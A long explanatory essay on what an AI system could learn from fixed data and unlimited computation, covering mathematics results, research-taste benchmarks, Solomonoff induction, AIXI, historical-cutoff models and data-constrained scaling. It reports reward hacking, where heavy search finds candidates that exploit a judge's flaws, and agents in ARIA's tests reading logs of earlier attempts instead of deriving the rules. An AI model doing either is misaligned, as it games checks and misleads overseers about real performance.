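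Results from mathematics indicate how far reasoning from existing knowledge can go. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions to or progress on 372 problems. The company withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). The model had received about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt, according to Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026). About 45 per cent of the papers, or roughly 325, have computer-checkable proof code, according to the Xena Project's *and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026).

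Like the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, these results came from reasoning about what mathematicians already knew, without experiments. That proof took months of expert guidance, but the model that produced these results received little help beyond the questions. The model was not a closed system, since it had learned from human mathematics and people had chosen the problems. But a sealed system with a proof checker could start with the same knowledge and the same list of problems. The model made progress on about 9 per cent of the list, and nobody knows how many of the rest more computation would solve.

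### Judging which research is worth doing

A proof checker cannot determine which research a system should pursue. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether AI models could judge proposals for AI safety research. On 92 pairs of proposals, the best model agreed with experts' labels 60 per cent of the time, compared with an estimated 77 per cent for people. Guessing would score 50 per cent on average, but with so few pairs the score would typically vary by about 5 percentage points either way, so the best model's score was only modest evidence of skill.

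Sarah Wang's *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE* (November 2026) reports on a rerun in which two newer models scored near chance and one scored below it. On a test this small, a score below 50 per cent need not mean a model is worse than a coin toss. But the rerun gives no sign that recent progress in mathematics has carried over to judging research.

*IdeaTaste* (2026) compared more than 90,000 AI research proposals with the work of human research communities in four areas of computing. The AI models were better at finding the directions researchers pursue than at turning them into the concrete approaches researchers go on to use. In a blind review, experts gave the lowest ratings to AI proposals whose ideas appeared in no human paper, which suggests that these were weak ideas rather than good ones researchers had missed.

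Different models do not necessarily give independent opinions. Trehan and Chopra (2026), in *Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction Choice*, used 80 paired choices drawn from 19 machine-learning papers. Different models shared some preferences that the papers' authors did not, such as for scaling up or generalising a result. The papers' authors did not necessarily make the best choices, but agreement among the models is weak evidence if they share a bias.

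Chen and colleagues describe a related experiment, Mirror Loop, in which models criticised and revised their own answers ten times without outside feedback. The change from one version to the next fell by 55 per cent, and the models mostly reworded what they had already written. After a single verification step in the third round, they made progress again. A closed system can supply such a step if it has a verifier suited to the question. *Self-Verifying Reflection Helps Transformers with CoT Reasoning* includes a proof that checking one's own answers guarantees improvement if the verifier's error rates are low enough.

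### How higher scores can mean worse performance

A mostly accurate judge can become harmful when a system searches hard for high scores. Suppose the real quality of candidate answers follows a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The judge scores nearly all of them correctly, but one candidate in 1,000 exploits a flaw and gets a score of 10 despite a real quality of −5. The table shows the average result when the system picks the candidate with the highest score.

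| Candidates examined | Average score of the winner | Average real quality of the winner |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.6 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 3.2 | 1.8 |
| 1,000 | 7.5 | −2.0 |
| 10,000 | 10.0 | −5.0 |

A modest search improves the answer, but a larger one almost always finds the flaw in the judge. Chen and colleagues report the same pattern with learned judges, where real quality rises at first and then falls as optimisation continues. A system with plenty of computing power is therefore especially vulnerable. It also cannot tell from the judge's scores when to stop, because they keep rising.

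Repeated training can make the problem worse if the model judges its own outputs. When the reward depends on confidence, training makes the model's most confident mistakes more frequent. Judges with different methods or training data may catch some of these errors because they are less likely to share the model's flaws.

Scores can mislead even when no candidate exploits a flaw. Moser and colleagues construct a series of updates that pass a timed test although each one makes the program worse. In a version with six tasks, the first program solves all six, but too slowly for the time limit, so it scores 0. Each update speeds up one task and breaks another. After three updates, the score has risen to 3, but the program can solve only three of the tasks. A closed system can detect this loss itself by occasionally repeating the test with a longer time limit.

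Schaul suggests using many narrow tasks, each with its own reliable scoring rule, instead of a single judge for everything. After the system had practised these tasks, a second critic would decide which ones had helped overall. This critic can be less precise than one that has to score every answer correctly, but it is still part of the system and can be wrong.

Better verifiers also cannot show whether the system is still working on the right question. Chen and colleagues point out that a system can have honest feedback, varied data and stable training, and still pursue a goal that is no longer worth pursuing. To detect this, it would need a standard other than the one it uses to measure success. A closed system has such a standard only if its fixed inputs include one or allow it to derive one.

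## What unlimited computation could learn from fixed observations

Suppose a closed system has a reliable verifier, a worthwhile goal, and unlimited computing steps and memory. Whether it can answer a question then depends on whether its fixed inputs determine the answer. The rules of chess determine the best move in every position, so enough computation will find it. A short record of coin tosses may not determine whether the coin is fair, and in that case more computation cannot remove the uncertainty.

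### Games with a perfect strategy

A program can solve tic-tac-toe by working backward. It labels every finished board as a win, a loss or a draw, then labels the positions one move earlier. A position is a win if some move leaves the opponent in a losing position, a loss if every move leaves the opponent in a winning one, and otherwise a draw. The program repeats this until it reaches the empty board, which is a draw. The nine squares can be filled in at most 362,880 orders, so this takes a modern computer less than a second. After that, the program never loses, and no faster processor or better algorithm could improve its result against a perfect opponent.

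The rules of chess also force every game to end eventually, so unlimited computation could label every position in the same way. Hutter used such games to argue that intelligence may have an upper limit, since a program that plays perfectly cannot improve.

Against an imperfect opponent, however, the rules do not fully determine the best move. In tic-tac-toe, opening in a corner and opening in the centre both lead to a draw if the opponent makes no mistakes. Seven of the eight replies to a corner opening lose, but only four of the eight replies to a centre opening do, so the corner is better against someone who replies at random. Another opponent might always take the centre if it is free and an edge if it is not, and then play perfectly. Only the centre opening beats that opponent. The program therefore needs information about the opponent's habits to choose well.

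Some mathematical questions have definite answers that no program can reliably find. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can tell, for every other program, whether it will eventually stop. If a program does stop, the system can find that out by running it, but if it doesn't, the system may never be sure. Programs with a fixed memory are an exception, because a larger computer can detect when they loop. But many mathematical statements are equivalent to questions about whether a program with unlimited memory stops. For example, a program could test 1, 2, 3 and so on, stopping only if it finds a counterexample to some claim about whole numbers, so it would run forever exactly when the claim is true.

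Axioms can also leave questions open. Kurt Gödel and Paul Cohen showed that the usual axioms of set theory, if consistent, neither prove nor disprove the continuum hypothesis, a claim about the sizes of infinite sets. A system with only those axioms could search through every possible proof without settling it. It could add an axiom that settles the question, but its original axioms would be just as consistent with the opposite answer.

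### Solomonoff induction

In the 1960s Ray Solomonoff described an ideal way to learn from observations when computation costs nothing. The learner treats every program as a hypothesis about where its observations come from. A program of L bits starts with a weight of 2^(−L), so each extra bit halves the weight. For observations x, written as a string of bits, the learner adds up the weights of all programs that fit:

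M(x) = Σ 2^(−|p|), over every program p whose output begins with x

The probability that the next bit is 1 is then M(x1)/M(x), the share of the remaining weight that belongs to programs predicting a 1.

Suppose the observations so far are 01 repeated 500 times. One program prints 01 forever. Another prints it 500 times and then prints only 1s. Both fit the data, but if the second program is 20 bits longer, the learner gives the first about a million times as much weight.

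The learner makes few mistakes if the true source is simple. If a program of K bits generates the whole sequence, the total weight of the programs that fit the bits seen so far starts at no more than 1 and never falls below 2^(−K), because the true program always fits. Each time the learner gives the correct next bit a probability of one half or less, the remaining weight at least halves, so this can happen at most K times. With a 1,000-bit source program, the learner therefore makes at most 1,000 such mistakes, however long the sequence runs.

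Solomonoff proved a similar bound for random sources. If μ is the true probability of a 1 at each step and m is the learner's estimate, then

Σ E[(m − μ)²] ≤ (ln 2/2) × K

where K is now the complexity of the source's probabilities. For K = 1,000, the squared errors add up to at most 347, so on average the learner's estimate is off by 0.1 or more at most about 35,000 times in an endless sequence.

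Both bounds are measured in observations, not steps of computation. A learner that stops receiving data after 50 observations may still make most of its mistakes later, and more computation will not prevent them.

The weights also depend on the programming language. If translating between two languages takes 1,000 bits, switching from one to the other can change a hypothesis's starting weight by a factor of up to 2^1000. Enough data will outweigh this difference, but a closed system may not have enough and cannot get more.

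No computer can carry out Solomonoff induction exactly, because some programs run forever without printing anything further, and no algorithm can always identify them. A computer can improve its estimate of M by running more programs for longer, but it can never calculate how close the estimate is.

Zenil and colleagues tested whether language models behave like such a learner. Their benchmark was a simple code that predicts each digit from how often it has appeared so far. A mixture that gives this code a weight of one tenth never needs more than log₂ 10 (3.32) bits more than the code alone. They gave 26 versions of language models streams of digits from a set of 177,591 programs, and none stayed within that margin. After 24 digits, the best model needed 4.5 bits more than the simple code, and the median model needed 36.5 bits more. These models could therefore get more from a short record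 without new data.

### AIXI and the upper limit on intelligence

Hutter extended Solomonoff's learner, which only predicts, to an ideal agent called AIXI that also acts. After each action, AIXI receives an observation and a reward. It considers every program that could be producing them, discards those that do not fit its history, and gives shorter ones more weight. It then takes the action with the highest expected total reward, assuming it will keep choosing in the same way.

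Shane Legg and Hutter later proposed a measure of intelligence based on the same weights:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Here π is an agent, μ ranges over all computable environments, and V is the average total reward the agent earns in an environment, on a scale from 0 to 1. The weights sum to at most 1, so no agent can score more than 1. AIXI has the highest possible score by construction, so on this measure intelligence has an upper limit that any real system can approach but not exceed.

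Even AIXI makes mistakes when it lacks information. If a prize is behind one of two doors and nothing in AIXI's history or prior favours either door, it will choose correctly half the time. An agent that always opens the left door will do better than AIXI in worlds where the prize is on the left and worse in the others.

AIXI also depends heavily on the language that sets its weights. Jan Leike and Hutter showed in 2015 that a badly chosen language can give great weight to worlds that punish any departure from a fixed routine. AIXI then never departs from the routine, so it never observes that the punishment is imaginary. Unlimited computation does not correct this mistake, because all of AIXI's observations are consistent with it.

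### When evidence leaves the odds unchanged

For any two hypotheses A and B, Bayes' rule gives

odds after the data = odds before × P(data | A)/P(data | B)

If both hypotheses give the data the same probability, the ratio is 1 and the odds stay where they were.

Physicists faced such a case after the Michelson-Morley experiment of 1887 found no sign of the Earth's motion through the ether, the medium thought to carry light. As Asimov Press' *Designing AI for Disruptive Science* recounts, Hendrik Lorentz kept the ether and proposed that objects moving through it shorten in the direction of travel, which would cancel the expected signal. Einstein's special relativity did without the ether. Both theories predict the null result, so it isn't evidence for one over the other. If one theory needs a program 10 bits longer than the other, Solomonoff's learner gives the shorter one 1,024 times as much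 weight, both before and after the experiment.

Benthall (2015), in *Don't Fear the Reaper*, uses Bayes' rule to examine how far a system could improve its predictions by changing itself. The system could apply the rule more accurately until it applied it perfectly, and it could compute faster up to the limit of its hardware. Benthall argues that it could not intelligently improve its prior, the probabilities it assigns before seeing any data, because a change that does not come from data could be right only by accident. Better data would help, but the system would have to interact with the world to get it.

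This leaves a closed system only accuracy and speed to improve. Benthall concludes that an intelligence explosion through self-modification alone is very unlikely, but knowing the limit does not tell us how far below it a system starts. Real systems also have not formulated most possible hypotheses. Solomonoff's learner gives every program some weight from the start, but nobody could give general relativity any weight before Einstein formulated it. A closed system can still gain a great deal by inventing hypotheses and working out what they predict.

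### How many coin tosses are enough

Suppose a system's archive contains 100 tosses of a coin that lands heads with probability either 0.50 or 0.51, and the system starts with even odds between the two. Each head multiplies the odds in favour of 0.51 by 1.02, and each tail multiplies them by 0.98. If 51 of the tosses were heads, the odds are 1.02 to 1. Even 60 heads would raise them to only about 1.5 to 1.

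If the true probability is 0.51, each toss adds on average

0.51 × ln 1.02 + 0.49 × ln 0.98 ≈ 0.0002

to the natural logarithm of the odds. Odds of 20 to 1 have a logarithm of about 3.0, so reaching them typically takes about 15,000 tosses. The results vary widely, as the table shows.

| Tosses of a 0.51 coin | Typical odds in favour of 0.51 | Chance that the tosses favour 0.50 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.02 to 1 | 46% |
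| 1,000 | 1.2 to 1 | 38% |
| 15,000 | 20 to 1 | 11% |
| 50,000 | 22,000 to 1 | 1% |

The order of the tosses makes no difference under either hypothesis, so once the system has counted the heads, it has everything the record contains about the coin's bias. Further computation could help only if the system found other evidence in the archive, such as a description of how the mint made the coin.

### Two causes that fit the same records

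More observations of the same kind do not always help either. Suppose the archive contains measurements of two proteins, A and B, in the cells of an extinct animal. Forty per cent of the cells contain both proteins, 40 per cent contain neither, 10 per cent contain only A, and 10 per cent contain only B.

In one model, A switches on B. Half the cells contain A, and B is present in 80 per cent of the cells with A and 20 per cent of those without it. The other model swaps the roles of A and B but keeps the same percentages. The two models predict exactly the same pattern, so measuring a million more cells would not change the odds between them.

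Artificially adding A to a cell would distinguish the two models. The first predicts that B will be present 80 per cent of the time, while the second predicts 50 per cent, because in that model A has no effect on B. If the first model is right, about 16 trials will typically give odds of 20 to 1 in its favour.

A closed system cannot run these trials on an extinct animal, but a record of the same trials from before the system was closed would be just as useful. Zenil and colleagues note that additional assumptions can also identify a cause. For example, if the records showed that A always appeared an hour before B, the system could infer that A switches on B by assuming that no third substance controls both.

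### How much an ideal reasoner could infer from a video

A video contains far more bits than a record of coin tosses, and people disagree about how much an ideal reasoner could learn from a video. *That Alien Message* (Yudkowsky, 2008) describes a civilisation where one person in a thousand is a potential Einstein. The stars begin to brighten and dim, transmitting about one bit per second, and after about seven weeks they have sent a grid of 4,194,304 bits. Scientists study the grid for years, and two theories survive. One treats it as a picture of objects in a five-dimensional space, the other as a cellular automaton. Ten years later a second grid begins to arrive, and its first 128 bits count against the automaton theory. The third grid forces a major revision of the remaining theory, and the fifth looks almost exactly as the scientists expect.

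Yudkowsky concludes that even Einstein came nowhere near to using his data efficiently. He argues that an ideal Bayesian reasoner watching a falling apple through a webcam would be considering general relativity by the third frame, though perhaps as a less likely hypothesis than Newtonian mechanics. He accepts that one bit cannot be expected to rule out more than half of the remaining probability. Even so, if the laws of physics fitted into a program of 8,000 bits, 8,000 perfectly informative bits could single them out, and the first grid has more than 500 times as many.

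In a 2023 reply, titotal, a computational physicist writing under a pen name, worked through what the frames would contain. The reply addresses a stronger claim, that a few frames would make Newton's law of gravity highly probable and give general relativity fairly good odds. titotal accepts that the first frames would be very informative. They could reveal that solid objects exist, move in three dimensions, and accelerate. But each further frame adds less, because it mostly repeats what the earlier ones established.

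The frames would not show that masses attract each other. Two falling apples move downward side by side, not towards each other, which to anyone who does not know about the Earth looks like evidence against a general attraction. Two apples of 0.1 kilograms half a metre apart attract each other with a force of about 2.7 × 10^-12 newtons. In ten seconds, this would move each apple by about 1.3 nanometres. (titotal's figure is about a thirteenth of this, because it treats the force as the acceleration.) If each pixel covers a millimetre, the movement is about a millionth of a pixel. A gentle breeze pushes on an apple with billions of times as much force as the other apple exerts.

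Many other theories fit the same frames. The ground might exert a constant force on everything, or the camera might be on an accelerating spaceship. Explaining the fall by attraction between masses requires an unseen object about 10^25 times as massive as the apple. The reasoner would also have to work out how the force changes with distance. Over a one-metre fall, an apple's acceleration increases by about 3 parts in 10 million under an inverse-square law and 5 in 10 million under an inverse-cube law, a difference too small for a webcam to detect.

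General relativity is even harder to distinguish from Newton's theory. The early evidence for it was a drift in Mercury's orbit, which titotal puts at 38 arcseconds per century (later measurements gave about 43), and the bending of starlight by 1.75 arcseconds near the edge of the Sun. An arcsecond is 1/3,600 of a degree. titotal also reveals that the pictures of an apple and grass in the reply are computer-generated and that the software included neither theory of gravity, so a reasoner that confidently derived general relativity from the pictures would have been wrong about the world that produced them.

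Yudkowsky's literal claim is easy to defend for an ideal reasoner, because Solomonoff's learner has general relativity among its hypotheses before it sees the first frame. Even titotal's spaceship gives the claim some support. Einstein's starting point for general relativity was that someone in a closed room cannot tell gravity from steady acceleration, and a reasoner comparing these two explanations would be close to that idea.

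But titotal is right that the frames would not make general relativity probable. It predicts the same pixels as Newton's theory, so the frames don't change the odds between them, which probably favour Newton's theory because it is simpler. A real video might include shadows, colours and growing plants, and one short set of laws that explained all of these could be more probable than a long list of separate rules. This might make something like real physics more likely than titotal allows, though nobody can run the calculation. The video still could not distinguish two theories that differ only in effects too small for the camera to record.

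Prior knowledge makes a large difference in both arguments. Yudkowsky's scientists already had advanced mathematics and long experience of testing physical theories, but they still had to revise their work after the third grid. A closed system with a physics library can look up general relativity instead of inferring it from the apple. Without a library, it would need records of something for which the rival theories give different predictions, such as the positions of Mercury. A few precise measurements of that kind would help more than years of webcam footage.

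### Models trained only on old texts

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has proposed training an AI system only on knowledge available up to 1911 and seeing whether it could derive general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915. The Asia Business Daily's *DeepMind CEO* reports that he described the experiment at a summit in New Delhi in February 2026. He presented it as a test for artificial general intelligence, a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities.

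Asking a system to derive general relativity from what was known in 1911 would mainly test its reasoning, because the inputs were probably sufficient. By then, Einstein had published special relativity and the idea that gravity and acceleration are locally equivalent, mathematicians had developed the geometry of curved spaces, and astronomers had measured the drift in Mercury's orbit. Einstein needed four more years and help with the mathematics to complete the theory, but few new observations.

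Researchers have tried similar experiments with other cut-off years. 张 (2026), in *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破* ("Can AI achieve an 'Einstein-style' scientific breakthrough?"), summarises reporting in *Nature* on several of them. Michael Hla, an independent researcher, trained a model on text from before 1900 and gave it observations that the physics of the time could not explain, such as the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal. The model once suggested that light breaks up into many independent pulses, which is close to Einstein's idea of light quanta. Hla also described the thought experiment about a person in an accelerating lift that led Einstein towards general relativity. The model usually failed, producing plausible phrases from old physics without a working explanation.

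Hla's model also had help that a sealed system would lack. According to the model card *GPT-1900 Contradiction RL v6*, one version was trained first on 22 billion tokens of old text, then by reinforcement learning to explain why 19th-century physics fails on particular observations. Someone who knew the later physics had picked those observations. A physicist in 1900 had to work out which of many odd results pointed to a new theory and which were experimental errors.

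In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) describe a larger model, with 13 billion parameters, trained on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931. They measured its surprisal, in bits per byte of text, on nearly 5,000 short descriptions of historical events. Surprisal rose for events after 1930, especially those of the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off. Unfamiliar names and vocabulary may account for part of the rise.

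Given a few example programs in the prompt and 100 attempts per problem, models trained on these old texts solved some programming problems, but only with one-line programs or small changes to the examples. In one case, a model was given a function that encoded text by shifting each letter five places forward, and wrote the decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus. The success rate rose slowly as the models got larger, but stayed far below that of models trained on web text. The examples in the prompt were new information, so this test doesn't measure what a model can derive from its archive alone.

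Keeping later knowledge out of a historical model is difficult. Levine and colleagues filtered their texts for anachronisms, but the 13-billion-parameter model still contained information about the United Nations and the division of Germany after the Second World War. Old books can have modern introductions, and some documents have the wrong date. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) tested several historical models on 2,344 events from 1700 to 2025 and found that they generally kept to their cut-off dates, but warns that this does not rule out leaks. Even a correct answer about an earlier event may come from a modern account of it. Telling a current model to ignore what happened after a certain date does not reliably remove later knowledge either, as *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) notes.

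The failures so far are weak evidence about the limits of fixed inputs, because the models are small. By the usual rule of six operations per parameter per token, training the 13-billion-parameter model took about 2 × 10^22 operations. The estimate for training GPT-6 Astra is about 46,000 times higher. Poor scans also make the old text harder to learn from. In controlled tests by Levine and colleagues, models trained on the raw output of conventional text-recognition software learned 30 per cent as efficiently as models trained on human transcriptions, and simple automatic cleaning raised this to about 70 per cent. They estimate that more than a trillion tokens of historical text are available, enough to train a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT.

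张 also describes an experiment in which Sendhil Mullainathan, a computer scientist at MIT, and his colleagues gave an AI model data on many simulated planetary systems that all obeyed Newton's laws. The model learned a different wrong law of gravity for each system instead of a single law for all of them. Solomonoff's learner would prefer one short law, so the learning method was more at fault than the data.

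Large current models can produce new concepts, at least in mathematics. In May 2026, an AI system disproved an 80-year-old conjecture by Paul Erdős. 张 reports that Mullainathan considers the disproof a real conceptual advance because the system introduced small new abstractions while combining ideas from the existing literature. Nobody has yet trained a system that strong only on old texts.

### Simulation in place of experiment

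A closed system that knows the relevant laws can learn a great deal by running simulated experiments. It could use the equations of quantum mechanics to calculate how strongly the atoms of a new molecule bind together without making the molecule. It could also test millions of bridge designs against known properties of steel.

A simulation shows only what follows from the laws and starting conditions the system gives it. In the protein example, if the system simulated adding A to a cell, B would appear 80 per cent of the time under the first model and 50 per cent under the second, but neither simulation would show how a real cell behaves. The data-processing inequality applies to a simulator's output as it does to any other calculation.

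Agents can discover laws in a simulation that someone else wrote. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA, 2026) tests whether AI agents can work out the rules of hidden simulated worlds. In early runs, the agents sometimes looked through logs of previous attempts instead of working out the rules themselves. The worlds contain new information for the agents because they do not know the simulator's code. A closed system that writes its own simulator already has the rules, although running the simulator may still reveal consequences the system had not predicted.

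Uncertain starting conditions limit prediction even when the laws are known. Suppose that errors in a weather forecast double every two days. An initial error of a thousandth of a degree then grows to about one degree in 20 days. Measuring the initial temperature a thousand times more precisely would extend the forecast by another 20 days, but a closed system cannot measure it again. More computation would reduce calculation errors, but the error from the original measurement would still grow.

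Simulation can, however, turn old records into new evidence. Urbain Le Verrier reported an unexplained drift in Mercury's orbit in 1859. In November 1915, Einstein calculated that his new theory predicted an extra drift of 43 arcseconds per century, which matched measurements astronomers had made long before. A closed system could likewise calculate where each theory it invents differs from its rivals, then search the archive for a measurement precise enough to decide between them.

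## Measured gains from more computation on a fixed dataset

Nobody can run Solomonoff's ideal learner, but researchers can measure how much a language model improves when they use more computation on a fixed amount of text. In experiments from 2025 and 2026, the best methods matched the results that standard methods would get from roughly 4 to 13 times as much text.

The usual measure is the model's loss on text it has not trained on. Loss in these experiments is in nats per token, and a nat is about 1.44 bits. A loss of 3.75 nats equals the uncertainty of a choice among e^3.75, or about 43, equally likely next tokens. This number of tokens is called the perplexity.

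### Why more passes stop helping

A model can read the same text many times. In the early passes it mostly learns patterns that also occur in other text. Later it can improve its predictions for that text by memorising particular sentences, which makes its predictions for new text worse. Larger models memorise more easily.

In 2023, Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues found that up to about four passes over a text are nearly as good as the same amount of fresh text. Their formula for the value of repeated text levels off as the passes increase. Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, point out that it cannot describe what happens when further passes do harm. They trained hundreds of models, with up to a billion parameters and 16 passes, and added a penalty for memorising:

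loss = E + A/N^α + B/(U(1 + R))^β + P × R × N/U

N is the number of parameters, U is the number of unique tokens in the text, and R is the number of passes after the first. E is the unpredictability of language itself. The next two terms are the losses from too small a model and too little text, and the last is the penalty. Each extra pass reduces the third term by less than the previous pass did, while the penalty keeps growing, so eventually another pass raises the loss.

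The new formula also implies a different balance between model size and passes over the data. For 500 million tokens and a fixed amount of computing, the best choice under the standard formula, which counts repeated text as fresh, was 10 passes with a 700-million-parameter model. Under the new formula, it was 3 passes with a 2.2-billion-parameter model. When Lovelace and colleagues trained both, the smaller model had a perplexity of 20.4 and the larger 17.7.

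### Larger models and ensembles

Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, asked how low the loss could go on 200 million tokens of web text with unlimited computation. With standard training, adding parameters or passes over the data eventually raised the loss. A model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million, and the best loss was about 3.75 nats.

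Much stronger weight decay solved this problem. Weight decay shrinks a network's parameters slightly towards zero at every training step, so a parameter stays large only if the training text keeps pushing it up. A pattern found in a single sentence pushes less often than one found throughout the text. The usual setting is 0.1, but the largest models did best at 3.2, about 30 times as much. With this change, and with the learning rate and number of passes tuned for each size, larger models were always better. The losses followed the curve

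loss = 0.05/N^1.02 + 3.43

with N in billions of parameters, so even an infinitely large model would have a loss of about 3.43.

Kim and colleagues then trained several models separately on the same text, each with different random starting weights and a different order of examples, and averaged their predictions. Three models of 300 million parameters together did better than the estimated limit for a single model of any size. One explanation is that text often contains several clues to the next word, and each model may rely on a different one. Large ensembles did best when their models were trained with twice the passes over the text and half the weight decay that were best for a single model, although these settings made each model worse by itself.

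| Method, with 200 million tokens | Basis | Data efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| One model of 1.4 billion parameters | Measured loss | 2.09 |
| One infinitely large model | Extrapolated loss | 2.29 |
| Five models of 1.4 billion parameters | Measured loss | 3.75 |
| Infinitely many, infinitely large models | Extrapolated loss | 5.17 |

Data efficiency is how many times more text standard training would need to reach the same loss. Standard training here already includes repeated passes over the text, with the number of passes tuned.

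### How far to trust the limit of 5.17

Kim and colleagues trained ensembles of up to five models at four model sizes. For each size, they fitted a curve to the losses and extended it to infinitely many models. They fitted another curve to the four resulting losses and extended it to infinitely large models, which gave a loss of 3.17. They then used standard training's results on 200 million to 1.6 billion tokens to calculate how much text it would need to reach that loss.

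Those results fit a curve that falls towards a floor of roughly 1.93 nats, with an exponent of about 0.235. Standard training on 200 million tokens is 1.82 nats above this floor and the estimated limit is 1.24 above it, so the limit is worth about (1.82/1.24)^(1/0.235), or 5.1, times as much text. (The small difference from 5.17 comes from rounding.)

The measured figure of 3.75 is safer than 5.17 because it does not depend on extrapolating to infinite ensembles. The 5.17 figure comes from curves with three adjustable parameters, each fitted to only four or five points. When Kim and colleagues repeated the single-model runs with different random seeds, the estimated limit moved by at most 0.02 nats. An error of that size in the final limit would change 5.17 by about 7 per cent. A curve of the wrong shape could cause a larger error, and repeating the runs would not reveal it.

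Kim and colleagues also predict that the gain will stay about the same for larger amounts of text, but this is much less certain. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, fitted a different formula to models trained on text from the same collection. In their formula, extra text helps a large model more than a small one. Using experiments with less text, it predicted losses at 400 million tokens to within about 0.006 nats, compared with 0.031 for the standard formula. But its predicted minimum loss with unlimited text is about 0.3 nats, far below the 1.93 predicted by Kim and colleagues. Two formulas that fit small experiments well can therefore disagree widely about much larger ones. The figure of 5.17 is less affected by this problem because it corresponds to about a billion tokens, which is within the range that Kim and colleagues tested.

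### Putting an ensemble into one model

Using an ensemble of eight models takes eight times as much computation as using one of them. Kim and colleagues reduced this computation by distillation, in which one model learns from the output of others. They had an ensemble of eight 300-million-parameter models generate new text, then trained one new model of the same size on a mixture of this text and the original. The ensemble had a loss of 3.32 and the new model 3.36, compared with 3.57 for the best single model of that size trained only on the original text. The new model therefore kept 83 per cent of the ensemble's gain.

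Even a single 300-million-parameter model could be used to train a better one of the same size, which reached a loss of about 3.43. Keeping the original text in the training mixture prevented model collapse. The result is consistent with the data-processing inequality because training directly on the text had left some of its information unused.

### Slowrun

Q Labs' *NanoGPT Slowrun* (2026) turned this kind of experiment into a public contest. Entrants train on 100 million tokens of web text, and the lowest loss on other text from the same collection wins. The main track allows entrants to use 64 of Nvidia's H100 chips for a week, about 100,000 times the computing that a small model needs for one pass through the data.

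Data efficiency in the contest is calculated by comparing a model's loss with those of standard models trained on different amounts of text. The standard models reach 3.0026 nats with 1.2 billion tokens and 2.9668 with 1.4 billion. A loss of 2.987 is 44 per cent of the way from the first to the second, which corresponds to about 1.287 billion tokens. Dividing by 100 million gives a data efficiency of 12.9. The table shows the same calculation for some of the records from early 2026.

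| Date | Main change | H100-hours | Loss | Data efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 26 February | One large model with strong weight decay | 6 | 3.402 | 3.9 |
| 27 February | Eight models | 54 | 3.264 | 5.2 |
| 7 March | Each model also learns from the previous one | 128 | 3.126 | 8.0 |
| 19 March | Larger models that reuse some layers | about 700 | 3.045 | 10.1 |
| 23 April | More models and several refinements | 2,176 | 3.001 | 12.1 |

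The first entry already has a data efficiency of 3.9 because Slowrun's reference models were trained on their text only once. A result of 12.9 is about 3.3 times that. Slowrun's figures are not directly comparable with those of Kim and colleagues, because their standard method trains on its text repeatedly.

Better methods also contributed to the improvement. In a separate track limited to one hour on eight chips, they lowered the record from 3.402 to 3.195 between February and late April, with hardly any extra computation. That drop is about half the size of the main track's.

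### The three steps of q0

The loss of 2.987 comes from *q0* (Mandal, Berman and colleagues, June 2026), a method that produces many different models without training each one from scratch.

1. **Saving many versions.** Each run consists of short cycles of two passes over the text. A cycle starts with large changes to the network, which move it away from its previous solution, and ends with small ones, which let it settle into a new one. Weight decay is weakest at the start and strongest at the end. The method saves a copy of the network after every cycle.
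2. **Learning from the previous version.** After eight cycles, each new version learns partly from the actual next token and partly from the probabilities that the previous version gave to every possible token. If the text says "sofa", the previous version may also have given "couch" a high probability, which tells the new one more than the single correct word would.
3. **Choosing and weighting.** The method tests all the saved versions on about 132,000 tokens kept out of training. It then finds the weights that make their combined predictions most accurate. A version with a fairly poor loss can get a high weight if it is right where the others are wrong.

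Like Solomonoff induction, q0 combines many explanations of the same data, but it uses at most a few hundred similar networks and weights them by how well they predict, not by how short they are.

q0 reached a loss of 3.003 with 256 passes in total, compared with 3.048 for eight separately trained models with the same number of passes. It matched their loss after about 56 passes. Without the second step, its loss was 3.028. The record of 2.987 took five runs and 960 passes.

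Increasing the number of passes from 256 to 960 multiplied the amount of training by 3.75 but lowered the loss by only 0.016 nats. Data efficiency rose from 12.0 to 12.9, but this overstates the gain because the standard models were also improving slowly at that point. They needed 200 million more tokens to lower their loss by 0.036 nats.

Other methods may add to these gains. Xu and colleagues trained models on the normal text plus a second copy with random words hidden. Even with strong weight decay, this helped about as much as having 1.3 times as much text.

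### A ceiling on repeated and rewritten text

Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis (2026), in *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining*, measured how much fresh text repetition can replace. If a model reads a text of D tokens and then repeats it r times, the effective amount of text is

D × (1 + R*(1 − e^(−r/R*)))

This never exceeds D × (1 + R*), however large r becomes. For models with 20 tokens of text per parameter, the fitted R* is about 19 at 14 million parameters and about 4 at 600 million. For the larger model, four extra passes are worth about 2.5 times the original text, sixteen are worth about 3.9 times, and no number of extra passes is worth more than about 4 times. Qin and colleagues tuned the weight decay, which may explain why extra passes level off in their formula instead of doing harm.

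They also had a language model rewrite each document up to 16 times in other forms, such as questions or tables. At 20 tokens per parameter, rewriting was clearly better than repetition for models below about 50 million parameters and clearly worse above about 190 million. The rewriting model was trained on much more text, so some of the benefit of rewriting may have come from outside the fixed dataset. A closed system could only use a rewriter trained on its own archive.

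*Continually self-improving AI* (2026) reports a gain from synthetic text with a larger dataset. The experiment limited training to 10 billion different tokens, with enough computation to read them 20 times. Adding documents generated by a model that had learned how texts in the dataset relate to one another worked better than repetition alone.

### Practising on artificial patterns

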